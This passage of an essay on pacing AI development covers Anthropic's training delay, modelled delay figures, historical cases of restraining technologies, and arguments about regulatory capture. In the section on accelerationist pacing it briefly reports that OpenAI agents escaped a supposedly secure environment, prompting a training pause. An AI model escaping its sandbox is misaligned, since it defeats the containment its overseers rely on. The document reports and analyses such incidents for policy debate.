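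Anthropic adopted two measures without waiting for Congress. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that it would try out a 14-day waiting period after training any model that "advances the frontier". It had also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. In the paragraph of the essay reproduced by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei says the delay would last from November to January. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, and Amodei says that no incident prompted the decision. A commenter on that post said the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

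Nine months earlier, Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to delay alone even without a significant lead. It now delayed alone, although Amodei wrote that American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". So competitive pressure is real, but it still leaves a company some room to delay. Rivals can't count on Anthropic to delay again, because the delay was voluntary and it could decide differently next time.

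### How much time the measures would gain

Lifland and his colleagues tested these measures in their model of AI progress. Its milestones include an AI system as good as the best human researchers, which would fully automate AI research, and a later system that could automate nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | What it delays | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Legal wait of 60 to 90 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
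| Legal wait of 60 to 90 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |

The figures for the legal wait are based on the generous assumptions that the law takes effect in January 2027, which would be remarkably quick for Congress, and that it covers every small improvement to a model, whereas Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. The 14-day figures depend on Anthropic continuing its experiment for the whole period in which AI takes over AI research. All the results are medians of wide distributions, so the true delays could be much shorter or longer.

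A short wait for new models can have a lasting effect. Suppose that help from AI doubles the speed of research every six months. Researchers who must always use models 14 days behind the newest would work at about 95 percent of the speed possible with the newest models, and would lose about 19 days of progress over a year. With a 75-day wait, they would work at about 75 percent of that speed and lose about three months. These numbers are invented, and Lifland's model is far more detailed, but its results are of a similar size. The example also leaves out that slower research delays the next model, so the losses build up, which helps explain why the later milestone slips further than the earlier one.

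Putting off a single training run does much less, because the rest of the research continues. The company's staff keep experimenting with its existing models, and the run can use whatever they discover in those six weeks. Lifland thinks the model underestimates this delay, though only slightly.

Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial", while Lifland's estimate implies that they would postpone dangerous capabilities by less than three days. The six weeks can still be a real commercial sacrifice, since they would use up half the lead of a company that is three months ahead of its closest rival. The estimate also leaves out the better security that Anthropic wanted the time for, which is useful even if the next model comes out only slightly later.

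Amodei should be more troubled by the comparison with his own September essay, where he hoped that slowing down would gain "even an extra year or two" for alignment research. The legal wait would postpone the automation of AI research by about two months. Lifland and his colleagues consider the wait a good first step but would make it longer.

### An accelerationist case for pacing

Ten days after Amodei's first essay, Venkatesh Rao published his accelerationist case for pacing. His motto, that slow AI is smooth and smooth AI is fast, adapts a saying from military training, where soldiers who rush a drill fumble it and finish later than those who take their time.

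Applied to AI, the saying gives an accelerationist a reason to accept some delay, because accidents cause delays too. Fortune reported in late September that OpenAI was pausing training for the second time, after its agents had again escaped from a supposedly secure environment. A worse accident might lead a government to shut down the whole industry. If that shutdown lasted a year, a precaution that delayed development by two weeks would be worth taking for speed alone, as long as it made the accident at least four percentage points less likely. A two-month delay would require a reduction of about 17 points.

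That case supports only modest pacing. A person who wants AI as soon as possible has no reason to accept a delay longer than the ones it prevents, so the argument can't justify the years of slower development that Lifland wants. It also treats an accident as lost time, so it would need changing to cover an accident that people could not recover from. Even so, it gives accelerationists and safety researchers some policies in common. Amodei also supports pacing, for different reasons, but calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable".

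Nothing in this record suggests that coordination among companies is impossible in principle. Competition, distrust and a statute that Congress can amend have held them back. The claim that coordination is infeasible with today's actors has more support. Four leaders endorsed pacing in a single day, but by early December the measures with definite dates or lengths were ones Anthropic had chosen for itself.

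The reason for the deadlock has changed since 2023, when no leading developer was willing to pause. In 2026 the leading developers say they want to slow down, and much of the resistance comes from officials who oppose both an exemption that would let companies agree and a law that would make agreement unnecessary. An election could change that. The officials' objections fit the view that coordination is possible but undesirable. They mostly didn't argue that the companies were unable to slow down. Sacks invited the companies to do so, and Trump's warning about bankruptcy makes sense only if strict rules would have an effect.

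The companies' escape clauses show that they take the danger of one-sided restraint seriously, though not that they are right about its size. Anthropic's delay is a small test of how large that danger is. If the postponed model comes out in 2027 and most customers have stayed, other companies will have some evidence that they can delay a model by six weeks and keep most of their customers. They would still know very little about the effects of a year's delay.

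## What past attempts to restrain technologies show

Companies have never jointly slowed AI for as long as a year, but scientists and governments have held back other technologies for months or decades, and some of those restraints have never ended. If coordination were impossible in principle, there should be hardly any cases of people refusing a valuable technology.

In a 2022 essay, Grace lists about ten areas where she guesses that concerns about safety or ethics have greatly slowed valuable work. By her account, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year. She adds that progress often stalls even when nobody is trying to stop it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. She concludes that the economic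 forces behind technology are "feebler than commonly thought".

AI Impacts, a research group that Grace co-founded, has looked for firmer evidence through its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which collects cases in which people gave up a technology they could have expected to gain a lot from because it would have harmed others. Its researchers have studied nuclear power, geoengineering (such as cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight) and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, estimates that geoengineering could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth of that. His biggest doubt about these cases is whether anyone in particular was tempted, since no company could charge the world for a cooler climate. AI differs in this respect because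 companies can charge for it.

AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists weapons, ozone-destroying chemicals and human genetic engineering as plausible cases that the group has not yet investigated. In some of these cases, particular states and companies had much to gain.

### Seven months without gene splicing

In 1972 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, joined DNA from a monkey virus that can cause tumors to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried about what would happen if the hybrid got into living bacteria, and Berg paused the work. By the next year, new methods let researchers combine DNA from almost any two organisms. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to stop certain experiments until an international meeting could assess the hazards.

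Many scientists protested the moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments, but they all complied. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference center in California, along with lawyers and 16 journalists, and agreed to resume the experiments under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed guidelines in 1976. The most dangerous experiments required airlocks and a shower on the way out. Some required bacteria weakened so that only one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory.

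Nobody inspected laboratories during the moratorium. Afterward the NIH, which funded most of the research, could withhold money from anyone who broke the guidelines. Companies didn't depend on that money, but *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015) found that they followed the guidelines more rigorously than most universities did. There were still lapses, such as in 1977, when a university team in San Francisco racing to clone the insulin gene used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified.

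The danger turned out to be close to zero. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, writes that scientists had since done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments with no documented harm to public health. An accelerationist can fairly call Asilomar a false alarm, but the disruption was small. It delayed some scientists by seven months, and the NIH relaxed its guidelines as evidence of safety came in.

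In a Michigan Public (2025) report on the meeting's fiftieth anniversary, the historian Luis Campos said it has become "this mythical sort of event". Its conditions were unusual. The field was small and had few commercial interests. The scientists raised the alarm themselves, and they feared that the government would regulate them if they didn't act. A law professor also frightened them with a talk on their legal liability if someone got hurt. Berg doubts that the same approach would work where people have money at stake or disagree about values. Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* finds at least two clear cases, and several doubtful ones, of scientists calling a moratorium until they could meet, so such pauses are rare.

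It is hard to know whether the scientists would have given up the research for good if the danger had looked worse. Grace notes that some of them thought science should never be constrained, and that most wanted to get back to work. Asilomar therefore supports the idea of a short pause with a definite end much more than the idea of a long one.

### The treaty that the Soviet Union broke

The organizers of Asilomar kept biological warfare off the agenda. Governments had supposedly dealt with it already. President Nixon ended the American program for offensive biological weapons in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention took effect in March 1975, a month after the meeting. The convention bans its members from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons. Nearly 190 states have joined, though a few, including Israel, have not.

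The convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union had helped negotiate the convention, but during the 1970s it expanded its weapons program behind a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. At its height the program employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments had suspicions but no proof until a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the program in 1992.

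This is the best historical evidence for the claim that a rival would sign an agreement and cheat. It also weakens one of the hopes behind AI verification, that someone inside a large secret project will talk, because in this case it took about 15 years for someone to do so.

Supporters of an AI agreement usually answer that it would have inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has them, and by July 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared, more than 72,000 tons. Syria still hid some of its chemical weapons and used them. Inspections reduced cheating but did not end it, and governments have not always accepted them. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that they would miss cheaters and expose American secrets.

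### Nuclear weapons

Early attempts to prevent a nuclear arms race failed. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority. The Soviet Union wanted America to destroy its bombs before the controls were set up, and America refused to do so until they were in place. Three years later, the US government's scientific advisers recommended against rushing to build a hydrogen bomb, and two of them, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested inviting other countries to join a pledge not to build one. In January 1950 President Truman ordered the work to go ahead without proposing such a pledge to Moscow. The Americans tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, and by 1955 the Soviet Union had one of comparable design.

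These failures are a closer parallel to a ban on superintelligence than the later treaties are, because they concerned weapons that at least one side had not yet built. But neither failure involved breaking an agreement, and nobody even offered one on the hydrogen bomb.

The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit their nuclear arsenals in 1972, when each already had thousands of warheads. They froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles and restricted defenses against those missiles. Each country monitored the other by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. But the freeze did not limit warheads, and a single missile can carry several. By 1986 the Soviet stockpile had more than doubled, to about 40,000 warheads. AI regulators who limit the size of training runs could make a similar mistake, since developers can improve AI in other ways.

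Later treaties went further. In 1987 the two sides agreed to destroy 2,692 shorter-range missiles and to admit each other's inspectors. A 1991 treaty limited each side to 6,000 long-range warheads, and a 2010 treaty set a limit of 1,550 deployed ones. The world's total fell from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,200 at the start of 2025. The end of the Cold War probably explains much of this fall, though inspections gave each side more confidence that the other was cutting too. The United States left the treaty on missile defenses in 2002, and it left the one on shorter-range missiles in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating. Russia suspended its part in the 2010 treaty, the last major one still in force, in 2023, and that treaty expired in February 2026.

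In the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections, in return for help with civilian nuclear power. The five recognized nuclear powers promised to work toward disarmament. In 1963 President Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them now. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty. Iraq was a member and hid a weapons program from inspectors until 1991. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. But South Africa dismantled six bombs and joined.

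Barnett and colleagues regard nuclear weapons as the real test of whether people can refuse a powerful technology, and they think we failed it because many countries built the weapons anyway. Grace counts non-proliferation as an impressive feat of global coordination. They are judging different goals. Opponents of superintelligence want to keep it from being built at all, and nobody achieved that with the bomb. Yet more than 180 countries have no nuclear weapons, including some, such as Japan and Germany, that could certainly build them. Many of these countries rely on American protection, so an agreement on AI might also have to guarantee the security of countries that agree not to develop it.

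The treaties also differ from an AI pause in how they end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reviews eight sets of agreements on weapons and the environment and finds that none specifies the conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse. They mostly set out how an unhappy member can leave. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice. Under an AI pause with the same notice period, a country could spend those three months preparing a training run to start the day it left.

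### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. Two years later, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. In 1992 members moved the deadline for a complete phaseout in rich countries forward to 1996. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and they have eliminated about 99 percent of the ozone-destroying chemicals the protocol covers.

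The Montreal Protocol gave countries that might have stayed out reasons to join. Members could not trade CFCs with nonmembers, so a country that refused to join would lose customers and suppliers. Poorer countries got ten extra years to phase out CFCs and a fund to help pay for it.

Cheating proved easy to detect because the chemicals spread through the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one of them, CFC-11, had risen by about 13,000 tons a year since 2012. Without entering China, they traced roughly half of the increase to the east of the country, where some factories were breaking an agreement China had signed. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell again within about two years. Training an AI model leaves no comparable trace in the atmosphere.

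Good substitutes for many uses of CFCs were not yet on the market when governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which weakens the argument accelerationists can make that CFCs were easy to give up because there were substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, had stopped looking for them in the early 1980s, when new rules seemed unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have them ready in about five years if regulation made them worth selling. The rules helped bring the substitutes into existence, much as subsidies helped develop renewable energy.

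American producers of CFCs came to support an international limit partly because they feared that Washington would otherwise restrict only them. DuPont also stood to earn more from the substitutes than from CFCs. Andreessen would, with some reason, call DuPont a "bootlegger", meaning someone who supports regulation in order to profit from it, but its support helped solve the problem.

### Cloned and edited babies

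In 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Dozens of countries then banned the cloning of human babies, but they never agreed on a binding worldwide treaty. The United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning in 2005, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. There is still no confirmed case of a cloned human.

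Countries have also mostly refused to allow gene edits that children would pass on. By 2020, 75 countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, a few of them with exceptions, and no country explicitly allowed it. Countries rely on their own laws, clinic licensing and doctors' opinions of one another to enforce this, and have no inspectors for it.

He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, broke the norm. In November 2018 he announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. A third edited child was born later. He had used a forged ethics approval, and several foreign scientists knew of his plans but did not raise the alarm publicly. In 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000. The norm did not stop him, and other countries found out only after the twins were born. But China punished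 him even though he had given it a scientific first, and no rival government hurried to catch up.

Grace thinks genetic enhancement is notable because countries hold back from it without an explicit agreement, even though it might make them more competitive. But Barnett and his co-founders are right that any advantage would come slowly. A government that improved its citizens' genes would wait twenty years for the first of them to start work, while a company can sell a better AI model as soon as it finishes testing.

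### The accelerationist reading

Accelerationists can explain much of this record by arguing that people restrain a technology when it is of little use or has a substitute, and fail when the potential gains are large. In support, Barnett and colleagues describe how Catholic monarchs licensed and censored printing presses but couldn't contain Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a munition, but its controls collapsed within five years as the software spread online.

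The encryption case strongly suggests that open-weight models will be hard to contain, since people can copy them as easily as encryption software. But in all three cases, one authority tried to keep a technology from people who wanted it. None was a deal between rivals who each gained from the other's restraint, so the cases are better evidence of how controls fail than of how agreements fail.

The rule also fits the five cases less well than it seems to. Nixon gave up biological weapons partly because they added little for a country with nuclear ones. The Soviet Union had nuclear weapons too, but it broke a treaty and employed tens of thousands of people to develop biological weapons. The two governments valued the same kind of weapon so differently that its usefulness would have been hard to judge in advance, which strengthens Drago's charge that the determinists' claim is unfalsifiable.

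Gene splicing also fits the rule poorly, because scientists saw at once how valuable it was and still stopped for seven months. Nuclear weapons offered enormous benefits, yet most countries have gone without them and the two largest arsenals shrank. A better rule would be that the larger and more immediate the benefit, the shorter or less complete the restraint tends to be. This is a problem for plans to stop superintelligence for decades. Scher and colleagues think that even a five-year pause might not be enough. The pattern is much less of a problem for a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, or for a limit that rises over time.

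### What caution did to nuclear power

Accelerationists' favorite example of restraint that worked too well is American nuclear power. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) reports that American reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build and cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. It attributes most of the increase to safety rules that kept getting stricter, sometimes during construction. Companies almost stopped building reactors in the United States.

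AI Impacts estimates the losses from this by supposing that the United States could build nuclear plants cheaply and used them for another 20 percent of its electricity. If they replaced coal, Americans would save $16 billion a year, and air pollution would kill about 20,000 fewer people annually. If they replaced natural gas, the direct savings would be small and about 2,000 lives would be saved each year. Gains as large as the coal estimate are probably no longer possible, since coal supplied only about 20 percent of American electricity by 2022. For Germany, AI Impacts uses a study of actual plant closures. Each year, closing half of the country's nuclear capacity added about $3.4 billion in operating expenses and climate damage and caused about 1,100 deaths. The benefit, from less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents, was $0.2 billion.

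Some accelerationists see the same thing happening to AI. *The axis of US decline*, from Faster, Please!, argues that many of the groups fighting data centers also oppose the small reactors that could power them.

Critics disagree about whether nuclear rules are too strict. Guerra and Khlaaf (2025), in *Fission for Algorithms*, defend the principles behind radiation limits and warn that governments are weakening nuclear regulation to serve AI. But some of the people most afraid of superintelligence agree with the accelerationists that the rules are too strict. *Can a technology really be stopped?* (If Anyone Builds It), a companion to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says that regulation essentially destroyed the American nuclear industry and that American drug regulators kill far more people by delaying medicines than they save. It concludes that people can certainly obstruct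 technology, and that it would be absurd to obstruct housing and medicine but not a machine that would kill everyone.

This reply is effective against the claim that restraint is impossible. Someone who believes that regulators held back nuclear power can't also believe that nobody can hold back a valuable technology. Barnett and his co-founders avoid the contradiction with their rule about substitutes. The reply is less effective against the worry that caution would mean giving up too much, since that depends on how dangerous AI is. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* offers a milder answer, accepting that nuclear regulation probably slowed American growth over the past 45 years but pointing out that those years were hardly catastrophic, because other industries kept innovating.

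The same post points out that American rules seem to have slowed nuclear research around the world, and that countries building reactors today still use designs from before 1970. If so, one leading country's restraint can hold back a technology even where its laws don't apply, which is some evidence against the idea that other countries would carry on if one held back. AI may differ, because Chinese laboratories already do a lot of their own research.

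Nuclear rules grew stricter over time, while the rules for gene splicing became looser. One likely reason is that the scientists who advised the NIH on gene splicing wanted the research to succeed and had a procedure for revising the guidelines. Korzekwa observes that a regulator, by contrast, is typically blamed for approving something that goes wrong but not for blocking something good. An AI regulator with the same incentives might keep a temporary limit long after the reason for it had gone.

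### How AI compares

The table sets AI beside the five cases.

| Technology | Who had to hold back | How visible cheating was | What they gave up | Shared fear | Visible harm first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing | One small field | Hard to hide from colleagues | Seven months of valuable research | Real but disputed | No |
| Nuclear weapons | Two superpowers, then nearly every state | Missiles visible from space, secret programs less so | Great military power | Strong | Yes, Hiroshima and the Cuban missile crisis |
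| Biological weapons | Nearly every state | Very low | Little for America, more for the Soviet Union | Uneven | No |
| CFCs | A few large producers, then every state | High, through air samples | A profitable product | Strong after 1985 | Yes, the ozone hole |
| Cloned or edited babies | Clinics and scientists everywhere | Low until a birth | Little in the short run | Strong, largely moral | No |
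| Advanced AI | A few companies and two leading states | High for huge data centers, low for small ones | Very large and immediate profits and power | Divided | Only small incidents so far |

The small number of actors seems to be the factor most favorable to restraining AI. Few companies can train the most powerful models, and most of them answer to the US or Chinese government. In this respect, restraining AI is closer to the US-Soviet arms talks of 1972 than to a worldwide ban on cloning. The number of actors may not stay small, because the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling. Making fuel for nuclear bombs also became easier after 1945, but that happened over decades, which gave inspectors time to adapt.

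*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) bases its plan for an AI pause partly on nuclear inspections and the control of chemical ingredients, and argues that voluntary measures won't be enough. Comparing scarce chips to uranium is reasonable, but the analogy is weaker once the chips are running. Korzekwa notes that anyone can recognize a nuclear power plant under construction, whereas a data center that trains AI may look just like one that updates a search engine.

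The value at stake is the strongest reason to doubt that AI can be restrained. No company in the five cases expected to earn as much from a banned product as AI developers expect to earn from their next models, and no government expected its army and whole economy to depend on one. But it is uncertain how much AI developers and governments would give up by accepting a limit, because that depends on what the limit is and on how dangerous superintelligence would be to its owners.

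Fear of nuclear war united rivals. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev declared together that such a war "cannot be won and must never be fought". No American and Chinese leaders have made a similar statement about superintelligence. Scientists can change their minds quickly. Climate researchers treated geoengineering as taboo for decades, but after the Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen wrote about it in 2006, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold in two years. Opinion could shift in the opposite direction on AI, making some research taboo, but this would be harder to establish because far more people have built careers on AI than on geoengineering.

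Restraint began without a disaster in three of the five cases. But CFCs were the only case with a large established industry, and governments agreed to deep cuts only after scientists had found the ozone hole. This suggests that restraining AI might also take a frightening event. Relying on one would be unwise, because people can draw the wrong lesson from it. Italy abandoned nuclear power altogether after Chernobyl, when safer reactor designs were the more obvious answer. The first serious AI accident might also be impossible to recover from.

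Restraining AI may also require a much higher standard of success. If Russia had hidden 100 warheads under the 1991 treaty, the balance with America would hardly have changed. Illegal CFC-11 emissions were less than 5 percent of the global peak, and the ozone layer could tolerate them for a few years. He Jiankui's experiment affected three children. A single secret superintelligence could affect everyone, and Korzekwa warns that if one system can be that dangerous, even restraint as strong as the world achieved with nuclear power would not be enough. Biological weapons pose the most similar risk, since one engineered plague could spread everywhere, and a major power cheated on the ban for almost two decades. If AI becomes dangerous more gradually, as thousands of systems take over more work, an agreement with some violations could still prevent most of the harm.

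## The argument that coordination would do more harm than the race

Many accelerationists would oppose even an agreement that every country signed and kept. Some fear the people who would enforce it. Others expect the largest AI companies to use it to protect themselves from competitors, or think that sick people would die waiting for cures. Better inspections wouldn't resolve these objections, which apply even if coordination works.

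### Who would hold the off switch

Stopping AI development everywhere requires somebody who can find large collections of chips, inspect them and shut them down. A tyrant would want those same powers, because an official who had them could halt every AI project except a favored one.

Verdon and bayeslord's objection to hierarchies, in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, applies to officials' honest mistakes as well as to corruption. If one country wrongly bans a useful medical system, patients there can point to a neighbor that allows it. Under a worldwide ban there would be no such neighbor, so the mistake could last much longer. Verdon and bayeslord like the idea of an archipelago of "network states", communities that form online, write their own rules and compete for members and money.

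Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, shares some of these fears, although his 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to draw attention to the dangers of AI. He warns that the machinery for enforcing a pause could push the world toward totalitarianism, and that a strict global ban might become permanent. If governments exempted their national security projects, AI work would move from companies to the military, where there is less public oversight and a greater risk that someone uses AI to stage a coup. The exemption seems the most likely of these dangers, because the governments writing the agreement would want it.

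Verdon's remedy is a "Second Amendment for AI", a topic of *Guillaume Verdon*, his interview with the libertarian magazine Reason. The Second Amendment protects Americans' right to own guns, and its defenders often describe it as a safeguard against tyranny. By analogy, people would have a right to run their own powerful AI, so that no single company or government could control the technology.

One reply is that the power to forbid AI is much smaller than the power superintelligence might give its owner. The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected nuclear sites for decades without owning a bomb, and it needs governments to let its inspectors in. An AI inspectorate could also work without its own laboratory, and Washington and Beijing could each veto its decisions. Plan A's remote halting of chips is harder to make safe, because either government could use it without the other's consent.

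The argument about failures at the top also counts against competition if a single failure could kill everyone. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 2 percent chance of making a fatal mistake. The chance that at least one of them makes it is 18 percent. Having many competing projects protects people from a single bad ruler, but it also raises the chance that some developer's carelessness kills everyone.

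A race can also end with one company or government in control. In an exchange on X with the investor Gavin Baker, Amodei argued that AI "structurally" tends to concentrate power, more because of how it improves with scale than because of regulation. He wrote that open-weight models help a little but mostly shift power to whoever has the most chips. He compared fair institutions to courts, which can seem stuffy and elitist but protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does.

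Amodei runs one of the companies that would hold this power, so he has an interest in making its concentration look natural, but the hardware requirements support his view. If 1,000 enthusiasts each bought an H100, together they would own only 4 percent of the 25,000 chips needed to reach 10²⁶ operations in three months. They could download the same open model as a large company, but the company could run far more copies of it.

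A right to own AI also carries a risk that a right to own guns does not, because one person with a rifle might kill dozens of people, but one person with a sufficiently capable AI might create a plague. If only one person in ten million wanted to create one, there would be about 820 such people in the world.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues for preparing for more than alignment, but it considers a more optimistic objection, that an aligned superintelligence could solve our other problems, so alignment is the only one we need to prepare for now. This is hard to accept when it comes to power, because an aligned system pursues somebody's goals. If a dictator wins the race, a perfectly aligned AI could make the dictatorship permanent.

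### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin proposed d/acc in a 2023 essay as a way to reduce the need for any central authority. He argued that societies tend to be freer where defense is easier than attack, as in mountainous Switzerland, because people who can protect themselves have less need of a powerful protector. He therefore wants to speed up defensive technologies, such as faster vaccine development, software that is easier to secure, and air filters and ultraviolet lamps that reduce the spread of disease. He also prefers decentralized tools, such as the system that lets users of X add corrections to misleading posts.

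Buterin shares e/acc's fear of concentrated power but does not rule out a pause. In January 2025 he suggested starting with legal liability for harm done by AI. If that was not enough, he favored being able to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical time. Industrial AI chips would need new digital signatures from international bodies every week to keep running, and the same signatures would work for every chip. The signers could not practically halt a rival's chips while leaving their own running, which would prevent the worst abuse that accelerationists fear. A government might still build chips that run without the signatures.

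Matthew Barnett of Mechanize doubts that people can develop beneficial AI first and leave dangerous AI for later. He argues that medical progress depends on many other industries. A bigger medical research budget in 1925 would not have produced MRI machines, for example, because they also required large plants for liquefying helium. AI agents that can do any job could build up all those industries, but safety researchers fear such agents most. He may be right about curing aging, but installing air filters doesn't require a general AI agent. Such defenses take years to install, which gives supporters of d/acc a reason to want slower AI.

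### Baptists, bootleggers and fixed costs

In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle described the alliance of Baptists and bootleggers, using the example of laws that banned Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because legal sellers had to close. The theory helps explain why such laws pass, but it doesn't establish whether they leave people better off. DuPont supported limits on CFCs, for example, and people were better off with those limits.

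Andreessen extends the suspicion to the Baptists. He writes that anyone who receives a salary or grant to "foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger, and he includes people at universities, think tanks and media outlets. By that standard, we should also distrust doctors who are paid to study the dangers of smoking. But Andreessen concedes that it is not enough to "impugn their motives" and that both groups' arguments should be answered on their merits.

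David Sacks made a similar charge against Amodei's November proposals. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he called them obvious "regulatory capture". He argued that they would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses use. In October he had criticized a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. According to *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026), the bill would classify models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier models, and Sacks predicted that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

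He has a point about that threshold. About 2,500 H100s running at half speed could reach 10²⁵ operations in three months. Renting them at $2.50 an hour per chip would cost about $14 million, which many startups could afford. Safety testing, which Alexander estimates would cost $25 million, would add 0.1 percent to the cost of a $25 billion model but nearly triple the cost of this one.

The usual solution is to exempt smaller companies. The legal publication Lawfare notes that Amodei cites California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, whose main requirements apply only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. For a company at that threshold, $25 million would be 5 percent of revenue. Startups dispute that such exemptions protect them, possibly because their investors expect them to outgrow the exemption. Exempting small developers also leaves a safety gap. VandeHei and Allen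 point out that safety advocates worry about small models too, especially those that people can download and alter.

Product liability, which Sacks prefers, doesn't require a startup to get approval before it releases anything. Constantin reports that from December 9, 2026, the European Union will treat stand-alone software as a product under strict liability, which means injured people don't have to prove that the company was careless. Product liability avoids much of the danger of regulatory capture, but it is a weak deterrent against the largest catastrophes.

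### How to tell capture from concern

A company might ask for regulation out of fear or greed, so the request itself is poor evidence of motive. The kind of regulation it asks for is better evidence. A company that wants to keep competitors out is likely to favor rules that make it expensive to enter the market but do little to slow the leader.

A waiting period for the most advanced models has the opposite effect, because followers can catch up while the leader waits. Amodei made this argument to Baker, writing that pacing hurts the frontier laboratories' business interests and helps challengers, including open-weight developers. On the day Amodei published his second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans. Such limits would also help followers, who could catch up whenever the leader reached one.

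Some of Anthropic's other requests look more self-interested. Stricter chip controls and action against distillation would hamper some of its cheapest competitors, whether or not they improved safety. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when he called for slowing it. The company had just made a profit for two quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares to the public while talking of a $30 trillion market. Karpf supports regulation but wants Amodei to have less power over it. Karpf's argument is a good reason for legislators to write the rules themselves.

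The best evidence that a company is sincere is a sacrifice it makes before the law requires it. Anthropic let in outside evaluators and postponed a training run without waiting for its rivals. Amodei also says he was working on AI's risks by 2016, years before he had a company to protect. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and some want to stop training new ones. Those who own shares could lose a lot of money if training stopped. But a cynic can reply that a six-week delay is a small sacrifice in exchange for years of favorable regulation. Anthropic would be more convincing if it supported a law that would clearly make it lose its lead.

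Opponents of regulation have commercial interests too. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) accuse established companies of trying to "pull the rope ladder up behind them", and promise to support or oppose politicians according to how they treat startups, which their firm invests in. According to Reason, Verdon's company raised about $14 million to develop a new kind of AI chip. Limits on compute could reduce the company's sales.

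Whether a company is sincere or selfish doesn't determine whether the law it proposes will save lives or ruin its competitors. Legislators can make regulatory capture less likely by raising the compute threshold as the frontier advances and by making the requirements grow with a developer's size. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends that the government be able to block models with a significant risk of causing a catastrophe, but it also warns against "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power". Most accelerationists would agree with the warning, so the dispute is largely about how much power regulators should have.

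### What a year's delay costs

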